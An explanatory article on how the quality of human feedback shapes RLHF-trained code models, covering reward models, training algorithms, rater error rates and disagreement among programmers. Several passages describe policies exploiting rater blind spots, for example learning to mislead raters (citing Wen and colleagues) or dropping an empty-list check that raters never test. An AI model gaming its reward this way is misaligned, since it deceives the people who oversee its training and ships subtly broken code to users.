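# How the quality of human feedback shapes language models that write code

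## How does a human judgement become a reward for a code model?

A code model is a language model that takes a request in ordinary words and writes a program in reply. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text and source code. They then fine-tune it on worked examples so that it answers requests instead of continuing the text. Both stages teach the model to imitate text, without showing it examples of what to avoid. To make it favour the better of two plausible programs, developers need judgements of which is better, and many of these come from people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training a model on such judgements.

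A lot of software now depends on how well this works. More than 15,000 professional developers surveyed for JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) estimated that AI agents had written, on average, about 47% of their previous month's work code outright. The figure is rough, because JetBrains, which makes programming tools, collected the answers in broad brackets, and its averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%. Still, the share is large enough that a recurring fault in a code model reaches a great many programs.

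### From two programs to one number

Suppose the request is for a Python function that returns the average of a list of order values, or zero if the list is empty. The language model in training, usually called the policy, writes two programs. Program A divides the sum by the number of orders in one line, and crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. Program B checks for an empty list first and takes four lines. A rater (a person who judges model outputs for training or evaluation) runs both on 10, 20 and 30, gets 20 each time, and picks A because it is shorter. The request, the two programs and the rater's choice make up a preference pair, which contains no indication that the choice was wrong.

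A policy writes too many programs in training for people to judge each one, and human judgements are expensive. RLHF therefore uses a second AI model, the reward model, to supply the reward, which keeps the need for direct human input low (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Lambert (2025) describes the usual design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers take a language model, often the one they have just fine-tuned, and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a request and an answer. They then train this model on preference pairs until the answers that raters chose tend to get the higher numbers.

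The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that a judge's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If the reward model gives program A the score a and program B the score b, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference a − b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

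If the difference is 1, the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% as scores of 102 and 101, so a high score does not mean that a program works. Lambert makes the same point about the labels: the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and sometimes both are wrong. The formula also cannot distinguish a preference from an oversight. If most raters pick the short program because they never see it crash, the scores that best fit their choices will rank it higher.

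### Raising the score

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to score the policy's answers to a new batch of requests, then update the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the scores are imperfect and a policy can learn to raise them without getting better. Most of this training uses one of three algorithms.

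Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses an additional network to forecast the code model's reward as it writes an answer. PPO then makes the answer more likely if its reward exceeds the forecast and less likely if it falls short. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a small amount in each round.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the forecasting network. The policy writes several answers to the same request, and the algorithm scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four programs get a reward of 1 and two get 0, the first two score +1 and the others −1. If all four get the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

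Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score is the shift in its probability from that frozen copy. A mistaken label therefore affects the policy directly.

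PPO and GRPO can use rewards from any source. Developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers can also repeat RLHF by collecting new judgements on the updated policy's answers and using them to refine the reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* presents this as a way to improve both the policy and the reward model over time. One reason, according to Lambert, is that each model has its own patterns of writing, and training is more robust with labels on answers from a closely related model than with labels on other models' answers.

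### Where the reward and the goal come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that the word "reward" can refer to. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a program that is correct on every input. The rater's judgement is the assessment a person can make in the time available. The proxy reward is the imperfect score that training uses in place of the true reward. In ordinary RLHF, this is the reward model's output.

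Their programming experiment used a public collection of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The true reward counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. The raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot study, they relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and left out complex inputs such as very large numbers. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so the researchers built a proxy that imitated how the raters tested programs. It gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 to the rest.

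The raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with the results of two easy tests (0.59), a crude proxy for correctness, than with the results of the full set of tests (0.49), even though the raters were free to run the code. The correlation between one rater and another was only 0.63, so the two easy tests predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as a second rater's verdict did. The raters were ten students working under time pressure, and more experienced or less hurried people might well do better.

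Error can enter at each step. In the averaging example, it first enters between the true reward and the judgement, because the rater tests the program on one list but it crashes on another. More can enter between the judgement and the proxy. The reward model has a limited number of pairs to learn from, so it may learn a superficial feature that happens to correlate with the raters' choices, such as the absence of an opening check, and apply it to requests that no rater has seen. Then the policy changes and starts to write programs unlike the ones in the pairs, for which the scores have the least evidence. A better reward model would reduce only some of these errors, because even one that reproduced the rater's choices perfectly would also reproduce the effect of the missing test.

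Code should be easier to judge than an essay because a rater can run it and see whether it crashes, but each run tests only one input. The averaging function has an unlimited number of possible inputs, and program A, which also looks right on the page, handles nearly all of them correctly. Even a deliberate set of tests can leave many cases unchecked. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, cites an expansion of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, to 80 times its original number of tests. Models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9% because some of the programs that had counted as correct were wrong.

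### Random mistakes and repeated ones

A rater or a test that gives a plain verdict of right or wrong can accept a wrong program, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Suppose a rater accepts 90% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones, so the false negative rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 30%. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, a right program earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The difference, 0.6, is Youden's J, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Gupta and Joshi show that when mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, they scale the training signal by J. At 0.6 the signal is weaker but still favours correct programs.

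The condition in that last result matters a great deal. A random error does not depend on any feature of the answer except whether it is right or wrong. A rater who hits the wrong button one time in twenty makes random errors. More labels will average them out, and no program can be written to trigger them. A systematic error recurs whenever an answer has a certain feature. A rater who never tests empty input will accept every program that fails only on empty input, and a thousand more labels from the same rater will contain the same mistake.

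A rater who overlooks failures on empty input can have the same false positive rate as one who accepts 30% of wrong programs at random. This happens when 30% of the wrong programs in a sample fail only on empty input. During training, however, the policy can learn to leave out the check for an empty list, because the omission shortens the code and doesn't lower the reward from the first rater. A growing share of its wrong programs then fail only on empty input, and the first rater's false positive rate rises above 30%.

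A single false positive changes which programs GRPO reinforces. Suppose one program in a group of four is correct, one crashes on an empty list, and two are broken in obvious ways. An accurate check gives the correct program an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If the check doesn't test the empty list, the correct program and the crashing one both get an advantage of +1, and the update pushes the policy towards them equally. Gupta and Joshi state the general rule that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false positives.

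Preference pairs differ slightly from right-or-wrong labels because they record only which of two programs a rater preferred. If the rater picks a wrong program over a right one, that single choice raises the reward for the wrong program and lowers it for the right one. The label counts as noise only if a careful and fully informed judge would have chosen the other program, so programmers can differ over taste without either being mistaken.

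### The forms feedback takes

Raters can do more than pick which of two programs they prefer. The table shows the main forms of feedback on code, using the averaging function as an example.

| Form of feedback | Example | What it gives to training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | The rater prefers program A to program B | An order, with no verdict on either program |
| Rating | The rater gives program A four out of five | A score for one answer, which developers can turn into pairs |
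| Written critique | "This crashes when there are no orders" | The reason for the verdict |
| Line-by-line marks | The rater flags the line with the division | The place of the fault |
| Hand-written test | The rater requires zero for an empty list | A check that developers can run on any later answer to the request |
| Users' actions | A user accepts program A, then deletes it | A plentiful signal with no stated reason |

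Pairwise choices are the most common form of human judgement, partly because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Interfaces often also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale, with no option for a tie, whose results the developers reduced to binary choices before training the reward model. A slight preference for an answer therefore produced the same label as a strong one. Ratings can also be reduced to binary choices. One common method pairs the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

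Critiques and marks on particular lines preserve more of what the rater noticed, but they make collection more complicated. Lambert notes that developers have explored them much less. Users' actions, such as a thumbs-down, a closed tab or a repeated question, are very easy to record but harder to interpret. For example, a user may close a tab because the answer was useless or because it was all they needed.

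A hand-written test is the only listed form of human feedback that a machine can apply again without a model to predict the rater's judgement. It also has the narrowest reach, because it covers only the inputs its author thought of. For example, a rater who doesn't think of an empty list won't write a test for it.

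## How often are people wrong when they judge code?

Researchers measure raters' mistakes by giving them programs already known to be correct or incorrect, usually from running a large set of tests. The error rates vary a lot. When three developers voted on which of two programs was correct, the majority picked the wrong one about 6% of the time. When programmers saw a single incorrect statement about what a function does, they accepted it about half the time. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the task, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which they were measured.

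### Choosing between two programs

The most detailed figures come from *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), in which 18 software developers compared pairs of short Python programs. Two thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, nearly all had more than two years' programming experience, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

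For correctness, the researchers paired a human-written solution with an AI-written one that had failed a thorough set of tests. For efficiency, they counted the processor instructions each program used. For security, they took programs that an automatic analyser had flagged as vulnerable and paired each with a repaired version.

Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, 6.8 when judging correctness and about 9 when judging efficiency or security. Three developers judged each pair, which took 23.4 minutes in total. The researchers put the cost at $6.10 per pair, based on California's minimum wage.

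The published scores give half a point for every pair the developers left undecided. Since Liu and colleagues also report how many pairs that was, the wrong answers can be separated from the ties:

| Criterion | Pairs | Majority right | Undecided | Majority wrong | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
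| Security | 207 | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% | 59.7% |

The difference between a tie and a wrong label matters for training, because developers can drop undecided pairs but will train on wrong labels without knowing it. If they dropped the ties, about 7% of the remaining correctness labels would be wrong, as would 13% of the security labels and 22% of the efficiency labels. Training on the efficiency labels would therefore do more damage per label than training on the security labels, even though security has the lowest published score.

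The security ties are still worrying. One program in every pair had a known vulnerability, so "equally secure" was always wrong, yet none of the developers reported low confidence in their security judgements. The difference was detectable, since the best AI model in the same comparison picked the safer program 99.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that general programmers lack the specialist knowledge. The developers judged correctness much better than the best model, which scored 68.9%, but those models date from 2024, so we can no longer learn much about AI judges from the comparison.

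A majority vote also hides some individual mistakes. If three raters each made independent errors 15% of the time and never abstained, their majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. A dataset with one rater per pair could therefore be much noisier than the table suggests.

### Judging one answer at a time

A rater who compares two programs can check where they differ, since one of them may be wrong there, but a rater who sees only one program doesn't have that clue. The ten students in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged single programs, and their error rate was 31% before the model was trained with RLHF.

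In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to assess two answers to each of several real programming questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a human. Each participant had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions. They could search the web and run code, and all of them ran some code. They still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

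The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The second figure is high partly because the researchers chose eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. All of these percentages are rough because the study had so few participants and questions.

They are also old. The answers came from GPT-3.5, and 52% of the 517 that Kabir and colleagues checked by hand contained incorrect information. AI-written code has improved a lot since then. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used AI agents to write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities, then fed unusual inputs to both the new and the existing versions. The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the latest human-written ones, and often more so. Raters today should therefore see fewer wrong programs,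 but they aren't necessarily any better at spotting them.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true, such as "the result is sorted", and raises an error if it isn't. Participants saw a correct function with an AI-written assertion about its result, and decided whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases.

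People accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, so Youden's J, the difference between the two rates, is only 0.23. Assertions are short and logically dense, so this figure may not apply to whole programs.

The share of wrong items also affects how reliable such a rater's verdicts are. If a rater with these rates judges 100 items and half are wrong, about 41% of the items the rater accepts will be wrong. If only ten are wrong, that falls to 7%, but the rater rejects about 23 right items along with five wrong ones, so more than four in five rejections are mistakes. As models improve, these false negatives could become the larger problem.

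Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much familiarity with code helps people find faults in it. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, looked for faults that the researchers had inserted into short Java methods. They found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with an AI chatbot, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They took twice as long over the unseen code as over their own. In the unseen code, 12.7% of the places they marked were not faults, compared with 2.4% in their own code.

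Raters nearly always read code they haven't seen before. The experiment was easier than rating because participants knew the code had faults, but harder because they could not run it. Missing a third of the faults doesn't mean approving a third of the faulty programs, since finding one fault is enough to reject a program and each unseen method contained five.

### A bug that two tests miss

One of the functions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Here is a plausible attempt at it:

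```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for a in numbers:
        for b in numbers:
            if a != b and abs(a - b) < threshold:
                return True
    return False
```

The function compares every number with every other and returns True if it finds a close pair. The condition `a != b` looks like a sensible precaution, because without it the function would compare each number with itself, find a distance of zero and return True for almost any list.

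A rater tries the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 with a threshold of 0.5 and correctly gets False, then tries 1.0, 2.8, 3.0 with a threshold of 0.3 and correctly gets True. Both branches work, and the code reads well.

For the list 2.0, 2.0, 5.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the function should return True because the first two numbers are zero apart, but it returns False. The condition compares the numbers' values when it should compare their positions in the list, so it skips any two equal numbers. More tests of the same kind might not reveal the bug. Randomly chosen decimals hardly ever repeat, and even with a repeat, as in 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, the function can return the right answer because 2.0 and 2.1 are within the threshold.

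Kaufman and Murali describe the same mistake in an AI-written assertion for this function. In their experiment, 76.9% of participants shown the correct assertion recognised it as correct, but only 17.6% of those shown the incorrect one recognised it as incorrect.

### Why raters miss faults

Lack of time is the most obvious cause. Kabir and colleagues' participants had about four minutes for each pair of answers, roughly half the time Liu and colleagues' developers took. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97. But the programmers who took longer may have spent some of the extra time confirming a suspicion. When ten other programmers reasoned aloud, those who thought an assertion was wrong usually worked through a failing example, mostly after they had already become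 suspicious. A longer time limit would help only if raters used it to look for errors.

Many people check code with only a few simple tests, as Wen and colleagues' students did. Oertel and colleagues supplied two simple tests with each programming task and let participants add more. Ten participants later said that they had checked their AI-generated code only superficially, and one described the method as "tests pass, zap, done". It is natural to stop checking once a test passes, particularly when nobody will review the verdict.

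Raters sometimes lack the knowledge needed to spot a fault. Among the code errors that Kabir and colleagues found in ChatGPT's answers, 39% involved the wrong use of a library, function or programming interface. A call to a function that doesn't exist can look natural to someone who has never used the library. Other faults depend on conventions outside programming. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) includes an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days when the industry's convention is to use the actual number of days. That experiment tested AI reviewers, but a human who didn't know the convention would have no reason to object either.

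General experience is a poor substitute for this specific knowledge. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 students in a first programming course succeeded on only 32.5% of tasks that asked them to work out what short AI-written functions would return. Among more experienced programmers, the results are mixed. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or Python expertise predicted accuracy. In Oertel and colleagues' sample, people who rated themselves as better programmers found faults faster, but those with more years of professional work were slightly slower. Hiring senior people may therefore improve accuracy less than one would expect.

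Fluent explanations can make people's judgements less accurate. Seven of Kabir and colleagues' 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. Kaufman and Murali tested the effect of explanations by adding comments to some assertions. Accurate comments did not significantly improve judgements. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required raised confidence from 3.99 out of five with no comment to 4.25, while accuracy fell from 62.7% to 54.3%. That fall could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with accurate ones.

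Readers can be wary of AI in general and still find a particular answer convincing. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of code reviewers said they initially trusted proposed changes less when AI had written them than when people had. Other irrelevant cues affect judgement. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same pieces of code with different labels (*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, 2026). The engineers rated the code slightly higher when the label named a senior author, but a note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. Partway through, the researchers began requiring at least one comment because some engineers had left none, even on code with inserted bugs.

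Finally, some faults are very hard to see by reading the code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two programs for a photo gallery website. Both look reasonable as source code, but only one produces a working, attractive grid of pictures when it runs. The paper's platform lets people run both programs and interact with the results before voting. It shows the results only once both are ready, so that voters don't favour the faster model. Running the code exposes a broken page immediately, but it helps much less with a fault like the one in the list function.

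### Paid raters at work

Volunteers in an experiment know that researchers are watching them, and most have some interest in the subject. Commercial raters may do the same task for weeks. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026) that contractors had lost work on OpenAI projects because they used AI to do it. Their jobs included rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, though the report does not single out code.

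Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the contractors said that people had been removed for using AI. One said this happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The rules forbid contractors who check others' work from using AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive wording and unusually fast completion.

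Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

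These accounts show that such conduct occurs, but we can't estimate how common it is from a handful of anonymous contractors. In a workforce of thousands, "all the time" could mean that 1% of people do it, or 20%.

Hurrying saves money. IBTimes Australia mentions reported pay of more than $50 an hour on some assignments. Liu and colleagues' developers needed 23.4 minutes for each pair, which would cost $19.50 at $50 an hour, so halving the time would save nearly $10 a label.

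The fourth contractor may be right about the random choices, since other people's labels can outweigh them. Deliberately picking the worst answer does more harm, because each reversed label cancels a correct one. Undisclosed use of AI could be harder to correct than either, even if the AI is more accurate than the rater. Three raters who consult the same chatbot about a pair will probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the label is right than agreement among raters who work independently.

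## Why do skilled programmers disagree about the same code?

When two raters choose different programs from the same pair, one of them may have made a mistake, but they may also want different things from the code. Suppose a request asks for Python code that adds up the orders in a spreadsheet file. One program does this in five lines and crashes if a row is malformed. Another takes 40 lines, checks every row and documents each function. The short program makes sense for a programmer who needs the total once and soon, while the long one makes sense for someone who has to maintain a library that other people use. The request doesn't mention either purpose, so each rater guesses or chooses out of habit.

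Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish between noise, which is disagreement caused by error or unclear instructions, and signal, which is disagreement that reflects real differences between people. They place labelling tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks with an observable answer, such as counting the words in a document, where disagreement nearly always means that someone made a mistake. At the other end are tasks that depend on the rater's own experience and beliefs, where no single label is correct.

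Judgements about code range from objective to subjective. Anyone can check whether a function returns zero for an empty list, but whether it has too many comments depends on who will read it. When a programmer picks the better of two pieces of code, the resulting label combines both kinds of judgement.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 programs:

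| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 programs, which sounds good. But each of them accepts 85% of programs. If they did that without reading any code, both would accept 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and both would reject 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), so they would agree on 74.5% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from luck towards perfect agreement:

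kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both raters had accepted half the programs and still agreed on 80% of them, kappa would have been 0.6. In a real example from Kraus and Kroll, two AI filters checked 7,795 questions for controversial content. The filters gave the same verdict on 87%, but kappa was only 0.09 because both let most questions through.

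Weighted versions of kappa count a large difference between two ratings more heavily than a small one. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works when there are more than two raters and not everyone rates everything. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), people rated written summaries of code. Alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python on whether a summary covered the right content, and 0.58 and 0.57 on conciseness. The higher agreement on content fits Kraus and Kroll's scale, since people can check a summary's content against the code.

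Reported agreement on general preference data is mostly between 60% and 76%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for comparisons of summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. The 60% figure, from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is for researchers comparing four texts at a time, so chance agreement was 25%, not the 50% expected with two. If raters pick every option equally often, the 60% and 73% figures represent nearly the same agreement after correcting for chance, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.46.

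Some of this disagreement disappears when people talk to each other. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a dataset of summaries on which researchers agreed about 65% of the time for the hardest comparisons and 80% for the easiest. After discussion, agreement rose to about 95%. Many of the original differences may have been mistakes that people corrected once the discussion brought out details they had missed, though some people may have just given way.

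There is little comparable evidence for code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged pairs from which a developer had already chosen. The annotators' majority choice matched the developer's on 83.3% of code completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chat answers. Each setting had only 30 examples, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The developers also knew what their own projects needed, which the annotators could only infer.

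Mittal and colleagues found that the criteria for good code also changed with the setting. Conciseness and error handling mattered in all three settings, but consistency with the existing file's syntax and structure appeared only for completions, and detail about the user's field appeared only for chat. In one of their editing examples, the developer chose the version with more comments even though it was less robust.

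### What 73 programmers preferred

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, tried to remove correctness as a factor by assembling 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. For commenting and modularity, they had an AI model write high-scoring versions of existing programs that scored low, then reviewed those versions by hand. For complexity and readability, they used human-written programs from public collections.

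The 73 raters had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. To qualify, they had to identify which program was more commented, more modular or more complex in eight pairs without error. Three raters scored each pair in the study from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. The interface showed them which quality differed and in which direction, so it is unlikely that the results came from raters overlooking the difference.

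The measure of disagreement is the average gap between two raters of the same pair. For example, three people rated two programs that generate Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and one with many. Their ratings were 5, 1 and 1. The gaps are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67. Mokhova and colleagues calculated this for every pair and averaged the results:

| Quality | What differs between the programs | Average gap |
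|---|---|---|
| Commenting | The share of lines that are comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | The number of functions and modules per line | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How fast running time and memory use grow with the input | 1.67 |
| Readability | A combined score from features such as line length and loops | 1.49 |
| All pairs | | 1.74 |

These gaps are large. If people picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random, the average gap would be 1.94, almost exactly the figure for commenting. People with firm but opposite tastes can produce the same number, so it doesn't show that the raters were guessing. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the same pairs, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the human ones. Random human ratings would have given a correlation near zero, so this is some evidence against guessing.

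Mokhova and colleagues left out standard agreement statistics such as kappa because, they argue, it would be paradoxical to aim for one correct rating per pair in a study of subjective preferences. This is a good reason not to treat the minority as wrong, but a weaker reason to leave out the statistics, since kappa doesn't assume a correct answer. It compares agreement with the level expected by chance, given how often people use each rating, and that baseline would have made 1.74 much easier to interpret.

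Neither measure can distinguish settled taste from careless clicking. To do that, researchers would need the same people to rate some pairs twice. The pace is somewhat concerning, since raters in a pilot got through about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds. Liu and colleagues' developers were far slower, but they had to work out for themselves which program was better, and judging a matter of taste should take less time.

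The raters' written reasons show that some of them judged the code by different criteria. In one pair, both programs found the longest sequence of characters that two strings share in order, and the programs were supposed to differ in complexity. One rater objected that the slower program takes exponential time, while another chose based on how well the code was commented. For a pair that computed greatest common divisors, one rater preferred the simpler version, reasoning that clarity matters more when only the divisor is needed. Someone who also needed the coefficients that the longer version calculates would have had reason to disagree.

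The study also compared five AI models with the raters. GPT-5-mini's overall distribution of ratings was closest to the human one, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.12 (0 means identical). On individual pairs, however, its ratings differed from the mean of the three human ratings by an average of 1.85 points. Qwen3-Coder-30B's differed by only 1.25 points, even though its overall distribution was much less like the human one. A model can give each rating as often as people do but to the wrong pairs, so a similar distribution is poor evidence that it can replace human raters.

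The human figure is the gap between two individuals, while GPT-5-mini's figure is its distance from an average, which is usually easier to match. So 1.85 and 1.74 don't show that the model disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with each other.

### Where the differences come from

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why raters disagreed in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors.

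Style was the most common cause of disagreement. Differences over length and detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and differences over formatting in 20% and 32%. Underspecified requests played a part in 20% and 22%. In one case, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer introduced itself in character and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of disagreements. These percentages overlap because one disagreement can have several causes.

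The sorting also required judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same examples independently, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6. The data are also general chat requests, not mainly code, so the percentages may not hold for code. The categories fit code easily enough. The orders request, for example, is underspecified, and a dispute about comments is partly about length. But errors probably cause a larger share of disagreements about code than about chat, since one rater may run the input that crashes a program while another doesn't.

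### One score for raters with different purposes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's purpose. Suppose 60 of 100 raters imagine a one-off job and choose the short script for adding up orders, while 40 imagine a library and choose the long version. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this split with a score difference of 0.41 in favour of the script. A hundred raters who had the same purpose but found the choice difficult could also split 60 to 40, and the formula would give the same score difference.

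Training then pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring response, no matter who is asking. A 60–40 split among raters can therefore become a policy that writes the short script nearly every time. More raters wouldn't help, because a thousand people with the same mix of purposes would split 60–40 again.

Pairwise choices also don't show how strongly each person prefers one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Their choices teach the chatbot to leave it out, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money. Similarly, someone who will use a program once might find the long version a minor nuisance, while a maintainer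 might find the short one unusable.

The general result is a theorem. With unlimited data, and pairs drawn evenly from all the possible answers, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. This can favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half the raters have a one-off job, half maintain a library, and there are four programs:

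| Program | Rank for one-off users | Rank for maintainers | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short script | 1st | 4th | 50% |
| Documented library code | 4th | 1st | 50% |
| Script with a few checks | 2nd | 2nd | 67% |
| Clumsy script with the same checks | 3rd | 3rd | 33% |

The script with a few checks gets the highest score, although it is longer than one group wants and less thorough than the other needs. It wins partly because everyone prefers it to the clumsy version. Without the clumsy version, the other three programs would have tied at 50%.

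Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it adds independent random variation of the same kind to each answer's value, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average value to raters. A rater's passing mood might work roughly like this. The purpose a rater has in mind doesn't, because it raises the value of one program and lowers the value of the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

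The problem is at least detectable. The researchers trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, using chat data in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With one kind of model, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted value when they trained it only on the helpfulness pairs, and 77% when they trained it only on the harmlessness pairs. When they trained it on both, without labels to distinguish them, the figure fell to 53%.

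### Majority labels or the whole distribution?

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice, which is simple and removes many individual mistakes. In the summary data that Gooding and Mansoor describe, taking the most common answer of three people raised agreement from 72% to 77%.

Their own experiment supports some filtering, but not too much. They trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each, chosen for different levels of agreement. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs learned most slowly and was the least accurate. The model trained on a range of agreement levels did best, ahead of the one trained only on the highest-agreement pairs. They suggest that when everyone agrees on a pair, the two responses often differ in obvious ways, so a model has less to learn from the pair.

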